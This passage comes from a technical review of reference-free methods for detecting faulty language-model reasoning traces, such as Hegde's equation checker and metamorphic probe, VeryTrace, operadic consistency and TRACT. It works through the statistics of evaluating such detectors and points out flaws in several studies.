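Here Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) approximates the chance that two wrong traces both outscore one correct trace, and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A) approximates the chance that one wrong trace outscores two correct ones.

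For an AUROC of 0.75 from 30 wrong and 30 correct traces, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.063. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 0.63 to 0.87, so the check could be anywhere from barely useful to very good.

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many traces, 120 of each kind. Adding only correct traces helps much less, and with 30 wrong and 570 correct the standard error is still 0.052. A good model produces few wrong traces, so their number usually limits the precision. The formula also assumes that the auditor chose the check before seeing these traces. Picking the best of many checks on the same 60 traces biases the result upward, and the standard error doesn't include that bias, as a later section explains.

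Another assumption is that the traces are independent. Traces of the same question are not, because a model tends to repeat its misreadings. Suppose the sixty traces are five attempts at each of twelve questions, and the correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.5. For estimating a simple rate such as recall, they then give about as much information as 20 independent traces, since 60 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20.

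Bootstrapping by question allows for this. The auditor draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, includes every trace of each question drawn, and recomputes the measure. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Dong used 10,000 repeats for the 110 defective programs, which came from only 56 problems, and got an interval of 20.0% to 40.7% around the 30.0% recall. Treating the programs as independent would have given roughly 22% to 39%.

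The bootstrap is less reliable for rare events. In a simulation with the same 56-problem structure and a true rate of 3%, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, so raw counts are safer to report when the false-positive rate is very low. Resampling questions also does not capture the variation from rerunning the auditor on the same material.

### A medical auditor with an F1 of 0.974

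*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which several language models play doctors and discuss a case. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, audited the discussions for ten kinds of failure, such as inventing a finding or assigning the wrong specialist. The sample used to validate the auditor was small and awkwardly chosen, with 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had passed for each kind of failure. Three medical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view became the label.

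The best result was an F1 of 0.974, for spotting a specialist who didn't suit the case. According to the supplement, the experts upheld 19 of the auditor's 20 flags and agreed with all 20 of its passes. If they had rejected one more of those flags, the F1 would have been 0.947. By an exact binomial calculation, one disagreement in 40 cases is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 13% on cases sampled this way.

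A bigger problem is that choosing cases by the auditor's own verdict skews recall. Measuring recall requires a fair sample of real failures, and this method badly under-represents the failures that the auditor passed. It works well for precision, because the 20 flagged cases are a fair sample of flags.

Invented findings show the effect most clearly. The experts upheld 13 of the 20 flags and found two failures among the 20 passes, and Zhu and colleagues report a recall of 13 out of 15, or 87%. But the auditor flagged only 10.4% of the steps it checked for this failure in the full study. Scaled to 1,000 such steps, the numbers look quite different:

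| | Steps | Share that experts called failures | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 104 | 13 of 20 | 68 |
| Passed | 896 | 2 of 20 | 90 |

On these figures the auditor caught 68 of 157 failures (the rows don't quite add up because of rounding), a recall of about 43%. The false-positive rate, by contrast, improves from a reported 28% to about 4%. This recalculation is uncertain because it depends on two missed failures in a sample of 20. The 95% range for that miss rate is about 1% to 32%, which would put recall anywhere from 86% down to 19%. Even the auditor's perfect recall for mismatched specialists could really be about 67%, since 20 passes with no misses can't rule out a miss rate of 14%.

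The team could have reported precision and the miss rate among passed cases, both of which can be estimated from the sample, or weighted the two groups by their real frequencies. Labelling more passed cases would have helped most, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Researchers often estimate how many of a model's outputs are wrong by reporting the share that a language-model judge flags. If the example detector were the judge, it would flag 41% of the weak model's outputs and 20% of the strong model's. The actual error rates are 72% for the weak model and 5% for the strong one.

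*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction. People and the judge both label a calibration set, which gives estimates of the judge's error rates, and those estimates then adjust the raw count. The algebra is short. The flagged share is the true error rate times recall, plus the remainder times the false-positive rate. Solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

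For the strong model this is (0.196 − 0.18) ÷ (0.50 − 0.18), which recovers the 5%. But dividing by 0.32 roughly triples any error in the numerator. If the calibration set had given a false-positive rate of 16%, the corrected figure would have been about 11%, and at 20% it would have been negative. For this reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* builds intervals that include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set.

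The calibration sample also has to suit the formula. The medical auditor's reported figures for invented findings (10.4% flagged, 87% recall, 28% false positives) give an impossible error rate of minus 30%. The reweighted figures give about 16%, which is higher than the 10.4% that the auditor flagged.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that sharing a calibration set between models needs its own justification, and warns that in a near tie even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time, and the judge's false-positive rate is 18% on the first and 20% on the second. If the auditor calibrates only on the first model and applies the result to both, the corrected error rates are 5% for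 the first and 11% for the second.

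## Recomputing the trace and testing it on a changed question

The simplest way to check a trace is to redo its arithmetic. Hegde's detector starts from that idea. It runs without an answer key or further calls to a model, though training it took 2,568 labelled traces. All its results come from one weak model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, on GSM8K.

### The static detector

A parser picks out the equations in a trace, and sympy, a computer algebra program, marks each one true or false. The detector then computes four signals from the equations and the question.

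- Equation validity is the share of the equations that are true. A trace containing 48 − 3 = 44 scores lower here even if its plan is right.
- Value overlap compares the numbers in the question with the numbers in the trace. It drops when the trace ignores a number or introduces one from nowhere.
- Goal engagement records whether the trace computes the quantity the question asks for, judging by the units and the wording of the question's last sentence.
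- Coherence records whether every number in a step comes from the question or from an earlier step.

The detector combines these signals with the trace's word frequencies to produce its suspicion score. Hegde also tried a fifth signal, for repeated steps, but dropped it because it didn't separate correct traces from wrong ones and wrongly flagged parallel steps as duplicates.

Equations are hard to extract from free text. An early version of the parser treated the minus in "60-20" as a negative sign, so it read the expression as two separate numbers and dropped the equation without warning. Hegde fixed that, but the parser still can't detect corrections, so it counts "12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48" as containing a false equation. Hegde didn't measure how often this happens, but it could matter a lot for recent reasoning models, which tend to correct themselves.

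The detector reached an AUROC of 0.741 on the 1,319 test questions, down from 0.770 on 400 development questions and 0.781 in cross-validation on the training data. Hegde obtained these figures after removing two leaks, which a later section covers. Each test question has only one first attempt, so the 0.741 is pooled across questions and there is no within-problem figure. Part of that score may come from recognising hard questions, since the words in a trace reveal a good deal about the question.

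### Sound arithmetic, wrong plan

Of LLaMA's wrong traces, 67.1% contain no false equation, so recomputing them finds no errors. Hegde used rules to sort 1,068 wrong traces from the training questions by type of error.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, sound arithmetic | 23.8% |
| Misread the question and solved a different problem | 23.7% |
| Computation error inside a good plan | 12.7% |
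| Never computed a quantity it needed | 10.7% |
| Set up symbols but never solved for them | 8.8% |
| No rule fired confidently | 8.2% |
| Never engaged with the question | 6.8% |
| Text cut off | 5.2% |

The detector does poorly on the two most common types of error. On test traces, it flagged 28% of the misread questions and 12% of the wrong plans, but also 18.3% of the correct traces. It was therefore less likely to flag a trace with a wrong plan than a correct one. This is partly because a trace only counts as a wrong plan if its arithmetic is sound. Correct traces don't have to meet that condition, and some contain an oddity that triggers the detector.

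The duck-egg problem from the first section shows how a wrong plan escapes. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. She therefore sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and makes 18 dollars. LLaMA wrote this instead:

16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true, so equation validity is perfect. The trace uses all four numbers in the question, which satisfies value overlap. It also passes the coherence check, since 48, 45 and 41 each come from the step before. The last line computes an amount of money, as the question requires. The detector therefore passed the trace.

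A person would notice that Janet can't have 48 eggs when the ducks laid 16, but only by knowing that 48 is the number of eggs she has. None of the four signals includes that kind of information. Hegde seems right to conclude that a better classifier over the same signals would have little information for detecting these failures, and to add that this doesn't rule out other checks that work without an answer key.

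### Turning the trace into a program

Hegde's second check uses evidence from outside the trace. It is based on metamorphic testing, a way of testing software when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. In Hegde's check, the expected change comes from the trace.

The method first replaces each number in the trace with its source. In the duck-egg trace, 16 becomes "eggs laid", 3 becomes "eggs eaten", and 48 becomes "the result of step one". The trace is now a small program:

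income = price × (eggs laid × eggs eaten − eggs eaten − eggs baked)

Next, the method changes one quantity in the question, runs the program with the new value, and asks the same model the changed question once. The probe supports the trace if the model's answer matches the program's, and refutes the trace otherwise. Hegde gives two such changes for the duck eggs.

| Question | Program's prediction | Model's answer | True answer |
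|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised from 2 to 5 dollars | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs laid raised from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Neither prediction matches, so the trace fails both probes. The verdict is right, but partly by luck, because LLaMA also got both changed questions wrong and the probe never uses the true answers.

The same method can expose a bad trace whose answer is correct. In the pen problem from the first section, where Mira pays for four 3-euro pens with a 20-euro note, the invalid trace `20 ÷ 4 = 5; 5 + 3 = 8` becomes the program `note ÷ pens + price`. If she pays with 40 euros instead, the program predicts 13. A model that calculates change correctly will answer 28, which refutes the trace even though the original answer of 8 was right. None of the static signals is likely to catch this trace, because its equations are true, it uses every number,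 and it ends in an amount of money.

A badly chosen change would tell the auditor nothing, so Hegde runs a probe only when five conditions hold:

1. At least one candidate trace uses the number. Changing an unused number shouldn't affect the answer, so good and bad traces would look equally consistent.
2. The number occurs exactly once in the question, so there is no doubt about what to rewrite.
3. The new value doesn't equal another number in the question. If the price of an egg became 4 dollars, a 4 could mean either the price or the eggs in the muffins.
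4. The question still makes sense, with no negative amounts and no half eggs.
5. The change moves the prediction of at least one candidate trace.

Of the 1,319 test questions, 937 (71.0%) allow a probe. The results below cover the 847 of these where the program could parse the first trace. The method cannot probe traces unrelated to the question, because they use none of its numbers, or proofs and other problems without suitable quantities. Each probe took 15.8 seconds on an NVIDIA T4, an old and fairly slow graphics processor, and the whole test run took about 4.3 hours.

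### Support is better evidence than refutation

| Verdict | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 241 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 606 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 847 | 31.6% |

When the probe supports a trace, the chance that the answer is right rises from 31.6% to 60.6%. The chance that it is wrong rises only from 68.4% to 79.9% when the probe refutes the trace. The probe refutes 83.6% of the wrong traces, but also 45.5% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio is 3.3 in favour of a trace that the probe supports and 1.8 against one that it refutes.

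The difference comes from how unreliable the model is. LLaMA answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. Two numbers rarely match by accident, so a match is informative, but a mismatch can just mean that the model slipped on the new question. Hegde therefore uses support to prefer one answer over another, and doesn't use refutation to trigger a second attempt. (None of the study's retry policies improved accuracy significantly, as a later section discusses.)

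Some of those refutations of "correct" traces may be correct. In a separate check on 1,500 training traces, Hegde used GSM8K's worked solutions to find the true answers to the changed questions. Programs from correct traces gave the true answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for programs from wrong traces. The other 22% of correct traces must include some that the software translated badly, but probably also some like the 20 ÷ 4 trace, where a bad procedure happened to give the right number. A validity check should refute traces of the second kind. Nobody knows how many of the 22% are of each kind, because the labels record only whether the answer was right.

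The probe's main attraction is that it reaches the failures the static detector misses.

| Traces | Static detector flags | Likelihood ratio | Probe refutes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | 28% | 1.5 | 85% | 1.9 |
| Wrong plan | 12% | 0.7 | 78% | 1.7 |
| Correct answer | 18.3% | – | 45.5% | – |

Most of the jump from 12% to 78% on wrong plans disappears once the probe's false alarms are taken into account. A refutation is modest evidence that a plan is wrong, whereas a flag from the static detector is slight evidence that it is right. Averaging the two scores raised AUROC on these 847 questions from 0.740 to 0.773. Hegde first compared different weights for the two scores on the test set, and so calls this result exploratory.

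### Mistakes the model repeats

The probe tests whether the model follows the procedure in the trace, not whether the procedure is right. Suppose that when the number of eggs laid was changed to 32, LLaMA had again multiplied it by the number eaten. It would have answered 178, as the program predicted, and the probe would have supported a wrong trace. Hegde acknowledges this weakness. Majority voting over several attempts has the same weakness.

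The probe supported 95 of the 579 wrong traces (16.4%), and 40 of the 180 wrong plans were not refuted. Hegde attributes the higher-than-expected rates of support to a model being more likely to get the changed question right if it got the original right. That works for correct traces but can't fully explain the support for wrong ones. If programs from wrong traces give the true answer only 7.2% of the time, then matches on a true answer can account for at most 7.2 points of the 16.4%. In the rest, the program and the model must have agreed on a false answer. The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the split is rough, but it suggests that at least half of the probe's misses on wrong traces were repeated mistakes.

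A stronger model would answer more of the changed questions correctly, so the probe should refute fewer correct traces. But its remaining mistakes might be more systematic, in which case the probe would support more wrong traces. Hegde expects the first effect and warns about the second but measured neither, so the 60.6% and 45.5% figures may not hold for current models. The study also didn't compare the probe with a majority vote, a language-model judge or a trained step grader, so it's unclear whether asking a changed question is a better use of the extra model call than one of those.

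### Translating steps into a formal language

Regular expressions can find "48 − 3 = 45" but can't record what the 45 counts. Some systems therefore translate the whole trace into a stricter language, so that a program can check more than the arithmetic. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. One language model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Another reads the trace and rewrites it as a series of computations, assumptions, deductions and a conclusion, each with a list of the earlier steps it depends on.

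A program reruns the computations, confirms that no step depends on a later one, and tests any constraint that has a formula. A language model judges the rest, receiving one deduction at a time with its premises and the rule it is supposed to follow. The rules include modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B") and transitivity, plus a catch-all called direct deduction for anything that doesn't fit the other rules. A trace is valid only if every check passes.

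The guarantee covers only the checks the program carries out, and the share of these depends heavily on the subject. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the program carried out 80.7% of the computation checks but only 10.8% of the constraint checks. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, it carried out 2.8% of the computation checks and 0.8% of the constraint checks. For puzzles like those, VeryTrace is close to a language-model judge with well-organised input.

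The duck-egg trace could pass the check with every calculation marked correct, even though its plan is wrong. If the translator records 16 × 3 = 48 as a computation, the program also gets 48 and the step passes. A language model audits individual steps only if they are assumptions, deductions or constraints without formulas, so it would not examine this one. The final audit covers the conclusion but takes the earlier claims as established. The check could catch the error if the translator recorded the choice to multiply as a deduction, which the auditing model could then reject, or if the first model listed a constraint such as "Janet never has more than 16 eggs", which 48 violates. Whether the check catches a wrong plan therefore depends on choices that language models make before any program runs.

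Zhong and colleagues hide the trace from the first model because a translator given the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace breaks, making the trace look valid. But in their second-stage prompt, they tell the translator to add any assumption stated in the trace to the list, so a false assumption can end up in the context that the auditing model uses to judge it.

They tested the verifier on its own on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the benchmark of expert-marked solutions. It accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8. That is far better than the roughly 2.7 for Hegde's detector, but the two were tested on different traces with different kinds of label, and VeryTrace uses an 80-billion-parameter model. If these rates held for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 29% of the flags would be correct. They may well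 not hold, because GSM8K is the easiest of ProcessBench's four datasets.

It is less clear how much the formal part contributes. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with more model judgements, accuracy on AIME 2025 after up to five rounds of repair fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The robot-planning results are better evidence because they include 100 trials at each size. Accuracy there fell by seven points on medium-sized worlds and five on large ones, and rose by one on small ones.

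They also tried to measure the effect of translation quality. A language model rated how faithfully each of 400 planning traces was translated, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 where the verifier's verdict was right and 7.55 where it was wrong. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a direct association between translation quality and performance. But the gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the ratings came from another model, so this is very weak evidence for or against an association.

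### What a formal check can prove

The gap in the guarantee is easier to see in work on computer code. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) translate a model's explanation of a program into Datalog, a language of logical facts and rules. They require that the code's real behaviour imply the model's claims, and that the claims imply the conclusion. Their system checks only the second requirement, and they leave the first to future work.

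One of their examples is a five-line program that sets *a* to 0 and *d* to 2, outputs *d*, then copies *a* into *c* and outputs *c*. The question is whether the program ever outputs anything other than zero. If the model correctly labels *d* as non-zero, the Datalog rules find the violation. If it mislabelled *d* as zero, the rules would find no violation, and the check would accept the false conclusion because it follows validly from that label. Checking the inference is still useful. The system caught six of eight wrong judgements about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, and validated the model's reasoning on 13 of 20 memory errors. With only eight wrong judgements, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

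In some fields, official guidelines already supply the rules. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) train a model to assess the risk of bias in medical studies. They call their method "verifiable process reward models", but the reward for intermediate steps comes from fixed rules, not a neural network. *MetaRigor* (2026), which describes a system for automating medical reviews, uses one such set of rules for randomised trials. An assessor rates five areas, including how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how they handled missing data. The trial is high risk if any area is high risk, and low risk if all five are low risk.

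A program can check with certainty whether an overall rating follows from the five individual ratings, but it can't tell from them whether the researchers randomised their patients properly. Pronesti and colleagues report up to 20% higher F1 than the best existing models, 6.5% higher than with rewards for final answers alone, and much better agreement between the steps and the final label. These figures show that the rules are useful for training, but they don't measure how well the rules separate valid traces from invalid ones.

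A model can avoid the translation step by writing in a format that a program can read. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), the model first learns to use a predictable structure from synthetic traces, then a verifier extracts the individual claims and compares them with the known facts of the case. This suits training, where those facts are available, but they generally aren't once the model is deployed.

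Proof assistants such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. Systems such as Safe (2025) translate mathematical steps into Lean after a model has written them. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its formal premises, but it may not mean the same as the sentence in the trace. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the step may be false, the translation may be faulty (as in the *LeanPRM* example with the misnamed theorem), or the step may be true but need a longer proof than the software found.

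Lean, like sympy, would accept 16 × 3 = 48. For Lean to reject the duck-egg trace, somebody would also have to formalise the question, including the fact that the eggs sold are those laid minus those eaten and baked, and doing that practically solves the problem. Lean is therefore poorly suited to school word problems, where most of the difficulty lies in understanding the question. It works much better on problems with a short, precise statement and a long solution, because formalising the statement reveals very little of the solution.

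### Two routes to the same answer

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) leaves the question unchanged and compares two ways of answering it. The name comes from operads, algebraic structures that describe how the output of one operation becomes the input of another. In one example, the model directly answers who was First Lady when World War 2 ended. It also answers in stages, first naming the President at the time and then, with that name filled into a second question, naming his wife. The score measures how well the direct and staged answers agree, and takes three calls to the model.

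Across twelve models, the average score correlated strongly with accuracy on each of four question-answering datasets (0.86 to 0.94). This helps estimate which models are accurate without an answer key, but it doesn't show which of a model's answers are wrong. To identify those, Bottman and colleagues added the score to self-consistency, here the agreement among three sampled answers, and AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.16. They describe the comparison as equal in compute because each signal takes three calls, but the combination takes six. Self-consistency with ten samples is a fairer baseline, and the gains over it were smaller but still positive on all four datasets.

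In those experiments human annotators had split up the questions, so the method didn't examine a trace. A second set of experiments used five reasoning models and took the sub-questions from their traces. Another model extracted the first sub-question and its answer, and discarded traces where it found no clear sub-question. Across the datasets as a whole, the score alone predicted correctness less well than three samples did, but adding it to the three samples raised AUROC by 0.13 on GSM8K.

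On the duck-egg question, the sub-question might be how many eggs Janet has left. If the model answered 9 and then 18, the disagreement with its direct answer of 82 would expose the mistake. If it answered 41 and then 82, the two routes would agree and the check would miss the mistake. Operadic consistency and Hegde's probe both rely on the model not repeating its mistake. On well-known questions, a model may remember the answer and give it by either route. The probe probably has an advantage there, because changing a number makes the remembered answer less useful. Operadic consistency works on questions without numbers, which the probe can't handle.

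### A combined score that awaits its first results

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses correct answers with invalid traces. In its example, someone buys an item for 40 dollars and sells it for 55. The trace miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "5 dollar adjustment" to reach the correct profit of 15.

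Their score combines four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Step validity comes from a verifier's probability that each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, with extra weight on the worst step.
- Support measures whether the trace leads to the answer, partly by altering a key step and seeing whether a model that reads the altered trace changes its answer accordingly.
- Consensus measures how far 16 sampled answers to the question agree.
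- Stability measures how similar the reasoning is among the samples that gave the most common answer.

The overall score is a weighted geometric mean of the four quantities, multiplied by 100. Shukla and colleagues chose it because a zero on any quantity brings the score to about zero, whereas in an ordinary average the other three could make up for it. The protection is weaker when a quantity is low but not zero. With equal weights, three values of 0.9 and a step validity of 0.1 give a score of 52, compared with 70 for an ordinary average. The protection will also depend on the weights and thresholds, which Shukla and colleagues plan to fit to expert labels.

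Consensus and stability are also computed from a set of samples, so every trace of the same question gets the same values if the samples are the same. They may help to identify hard questions, but they can't raise the within-problem AUROC by themselves, and a valid trace will get a low score if the model usually fails on that question. Choosing between attempts at the same question would depend entirely on step validity and support.

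Shukla and colleagues have published the design of a study on GSM8K and MATH, with 2,400 expert-labelled responses, but have not yet run it. The sample is this large because responses with a correct answer and an invalid trace may be rare. If one response in ten is of this kind, the sample would contain about 240 of them.

The method will also require a lot of computation and will sometimes return no score. Altering a step is informative only if the edit changes one claim and nothing else, so two independent validators, or a symbolic checker, must approve each edit. The score needs at least two approved edits. If each edit has a 55% chance of approval, a figure assumed for planning, 42.5% of traces would have no score after three attempts and 13.1% after five. Shukla and colleagues expect the full procedure to use 12 to 25 times as many tokens as answering the question once, and recommend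 it for expert review and for auditing datasets.

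## Features of wording and structure

The checks in the previous section need equations, numbers or a formal translation. Other detectors need only text, because they count features such as hedging words, question marks and words per step without verifying any step. They work on any subject and take very little compute. They are based on the idea that a model tends to write differently when its reasoning goes wrong. But models also write differently on hard questions, and each model has its own style, so these detectors may be measuring difficulty or style instead of errors.

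### How TRACT builds its score

TRACT, the detector that Zollicoffer and colleagues built, takes ten traces that one model wrote for the same question. It deletes any step that states the answer, such as "Final Answer: 8", and computes eleven features from the remaining steps. A plus in the table means that a higher value makes the traces more suspicious.

| Block | Feature | Sign |
|---|---|---|
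| Coherence | Question marks per step | + |
| Coherence | Words per step | + |
| Coherence | Share of steps no longer than the step before | + |
| Structure | Slope of hedging words over the trace | + |
| Structure | Share of steps containing a colon | − |
| Structure | Words in the longest step | − |
| Structure | Steps in the longest of the ten traces | + |
| Structure | Slope of the variation in step length | + |
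| Content | Vocabulary difference between traces, middle step | + |
| Content | Vocabulary difference between traces, last step | + |
| Content | Share of steps repeating a capitalised word from the step before | + |

TRACT puts the features on a common scale by subtracting the median, dividing by the interquartile range and capping the result at 3 in either direction. Within a block, all features have equal weight apart from their signs. The score is

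score = S + (1 − α) × (C + V), where α = exp(−(w − 28)² ÷ 100)

S, C and V are the totals for the structure, coherence and content blocks, and w is the average number of words per step. The factor 1 − α is a gate that reduces the influence of coherence and content when steps are around 28 words long. Zollicoffer and colleagues explain that a question may be a sign of confusion in a terse derivation but of careful exposition in a long paragraph. The coherence and content blocks count at 98% of full strength at 8 words per step, 63% at 18 words, and zero at 28 words. But the gate is symmetric, so they count at 98% again at 48 words per step, even though those traces are wordier still.

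A short trace for the pen question, in which Mira buys four 3-euro pens with a 20-euro note, shows how the features work.

| Step | Words | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|
| Four pens cost 12 euros. | 5 | 0 |
| She pays with 20 euros. | 5 | 0 |
| Maybe the change is 7 euros. | 6 | 1 |
| However, it might be 8 euros. | 6 | 2 |

The hedging slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the counts 0, 0, 1 and 2 at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which is 0.875 ÷ 0.3125 = 2.8. The fraction of the last three steps that are no longer than the step before is 2/3, or 0.67. If a second trace ends "So the change is 8 euros", the last steps of the two traces share 2 of 10 distinct words, so their vocabulary difference is 0.8 even though they give the same answer.

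The increase in hedges counts against this trace, even though it ends on the right amount. The earlier duck-egg trace multiplies where it should subtract, but it contains no hedges, so its hedge slope is zero.

### Choosing the signs and constants

Zollicoffer and colleagues use intuition to justify whether each feature counts for or against a trace. A high average step length suggests hedging and counts against the trace, while one very long step suggests concentrated reasoning and counts in its favour. The opposite interpretations are also plausible, and a trace with long steps will often score high on both features.

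The paper does not derive the gate's centre of 28 or its variance of 50 (the source of the 100 in the formula), and it describes no separate development set for choosing the constants or the signs. Eleven signs allow 2,048 combinations, so anyone who chose them after seeing the benchmark results could have fitted those results quite closely.

There is some evidence that the full score was not closely fitted to these benchmarks. On the maths benchmark, the content block alone averaged an AUROC of 0.803 across the five models, compared with 0.789 for the full score. On causal reasoning, the structure block alone reached 0.663, compared with 0.650 for the full score. Someone tuning the score closely to these benchmarks would probably have noticed that dropping blocks improved it.

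### Replacing or removing the answer

A detector meant to assess reasoning should still work when the final answer doesn't reveal whether the trace is correct. Zollicoffer and colleagues propose two tests for this. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and states it in the same format in every trace. REMOVE deletes the statement of the final answer. Both keep the rest of the trace and its original label. For example, if a trace computes 20 − 12 = 7 and gives 7 as its answer, FORCE changes the answer to 8, but the trace is still labeled incorrect.

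TRACT and seven rival detectors were tested on five models and four benchmarks: tracking swapped objects, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition maths (MATH-500) and judging causal claims. Every detector received the same ten traces per question. TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE.

Some of the competing methods could not tell correct traces from incorrect ones under FORCE. One measures only how often the ten answers match, so it scored exactly 0.5 once all the answers were the same. The results for RACE are more informative, because it was designed to assess reasoning as well as answers. On Gemma-3-27B's science traces, it scored 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE. A score of 0.243 means that it usually rated correct traces as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones.

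TRACT's scores also changed, though less. They were identical on object tracking and causal claims but changed by up to 0.14 on MATH-500.

| Model (MATH-500) | Original AUROC | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.796 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.813 | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.754 | 0.675 | 0.756 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.764 | 0.671 | 0.627 |
| Nova Pro | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.813 |

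These shifts are surprising because TRACT is supposed to delete answer announcements before it computes anything. The deletion rule may have missed some of them in the maths traces, in which case part of the original score came from the answers.

Zollicoffer and colleagues rightly call the tests necessary but not sufficient. A detector that only counted the words in the question would pass both, since neither test changes the question. TRACT is also vulnerable to this problem because it gives one score per question. It cannot rank attempts at the same question, so its within-problem AUROC is 0.5 by design. All its success could come from estimating question difficulty well.

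Combining TRACT with one of seven rivals reportedly raises average AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20 over TRACT alone, but those figures use whichever rival did best on each benchmark. For Gemma, the reported average is 0.800, compared with 0.774 when the partner is always the answer-matching detector and 0.746 for TRACT alone.

### Hedging in short explanations

Hedging was also a sign of error in a study of classroom transcripts, although the study analyzed short justifications rather than reasoning traces. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models label what teachers were doing in each utterance, such as restating a student's idea or pressing for accuracy, and briefly explain each label. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) used the words of 30,300 explanations to predict whether the labels matched those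 of trained educators. No transcript appeared in both the training and test data.

On the held-out transcripts, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.83. The paper also gives a range of 0.830 to 0.854, but 0.854 is the recall. F1 varied with the model that did the labelling, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3. The positive class seems to be correct labels, since Ahtisham and colleagues value high recall for keeping valid ones. If so, about 54% of the labels were correct, and calling every label correct would give an F1 of 0.70. The classifier flagged roughly 76% of wrong labels and 15% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5.

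The general classifier's performance may come partly from recognising which label the model chose. Explanations of different labels use different words, and some labels are much harder to get right. The classifier's F1 was about 0.93 for "pressing for accuracy" but 0.15 for "getting students to relate to another's ideas". A classifier that had learned only that the second label is usually wrong would show this pattern. Training a separate classifier for that label raised F1 to 0.46, so the explanations do contain some information about correctness beyond the choice of label.

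The counts of individual words are less convincing. Correct explanations contained 0.18 causal words such as "because" per 100 words, compared with 0.12 in incorrect ones. Explanations were about 20 words long, so there was roughly one causal word in every 28 correct explanations. Causal words are therefore far too rare to show whether a particular explanation is correct.

Ahtisham and colleagues also found more hedging in explanations of wrong labels. Their example is an explanation that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". They treat "might" as revealing the model's uncertainty, but the sentence describes the student's idea, so the hedge is little evidence of how sure the model was. The same sentence also contains "because", which they count as a sign of correctness.

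### Maths, science and code

A feature that works well in one subject can fail in another. Chi (2026) applied one family of features to 31,040 traces from a single 8-billion-parameter model in *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text*. Three of the features measure vocabulary overlap between 40-word windows of a trace, including how often the trace returns to earlier words. Two others use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, so they cannot be computed from the text alone. Chi fitted a separate classifier for each subject and tested it on new questions.

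| Subject | AUROC | Change in accuracy from picking the best-scoring of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.982 | +10.0 points |
| Science | 0.841 | +8.0 points |
| Code | 0.407 | −0.6 points |

The maths result is very high for features that don't check the mathematics, and question difficulty probably explains much of it. The classifier reached 95% of its final AUROC after a tenth of each trace, when few attempts can have contained a visible error. The 31,040 traces also come from far fewer questions, only about 120 of them in maths. But difficulty can't explain all of it, because choosing among attempts at the same question improved accuracy by ten points, and an estimate of the question's difficulty wouldn't help with that choice.

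Chi tried several ways to make the method work for code. The best of 83 features designed for code reached an AUROC of 0.565, a small neural network got about 0.50, and a separate classifier with 19 features got 0.481 on new problems. Removing circular passages from the model's reasoning changed the AUROC for code by only 0.006. In maths, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.502 to 0.453. Chi concludes that the circular passages carry signal in maths, but an AUROC of 0.502 is about chance, so the method had no signal on that subset even with those passages included.

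Chi's explanation is that a program's correctness depends on what happens when it runs, which fluent text can easily misdescribe. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The AUROC of 0.407 is below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the patterns learned on the training problems may have reversed on new ones.

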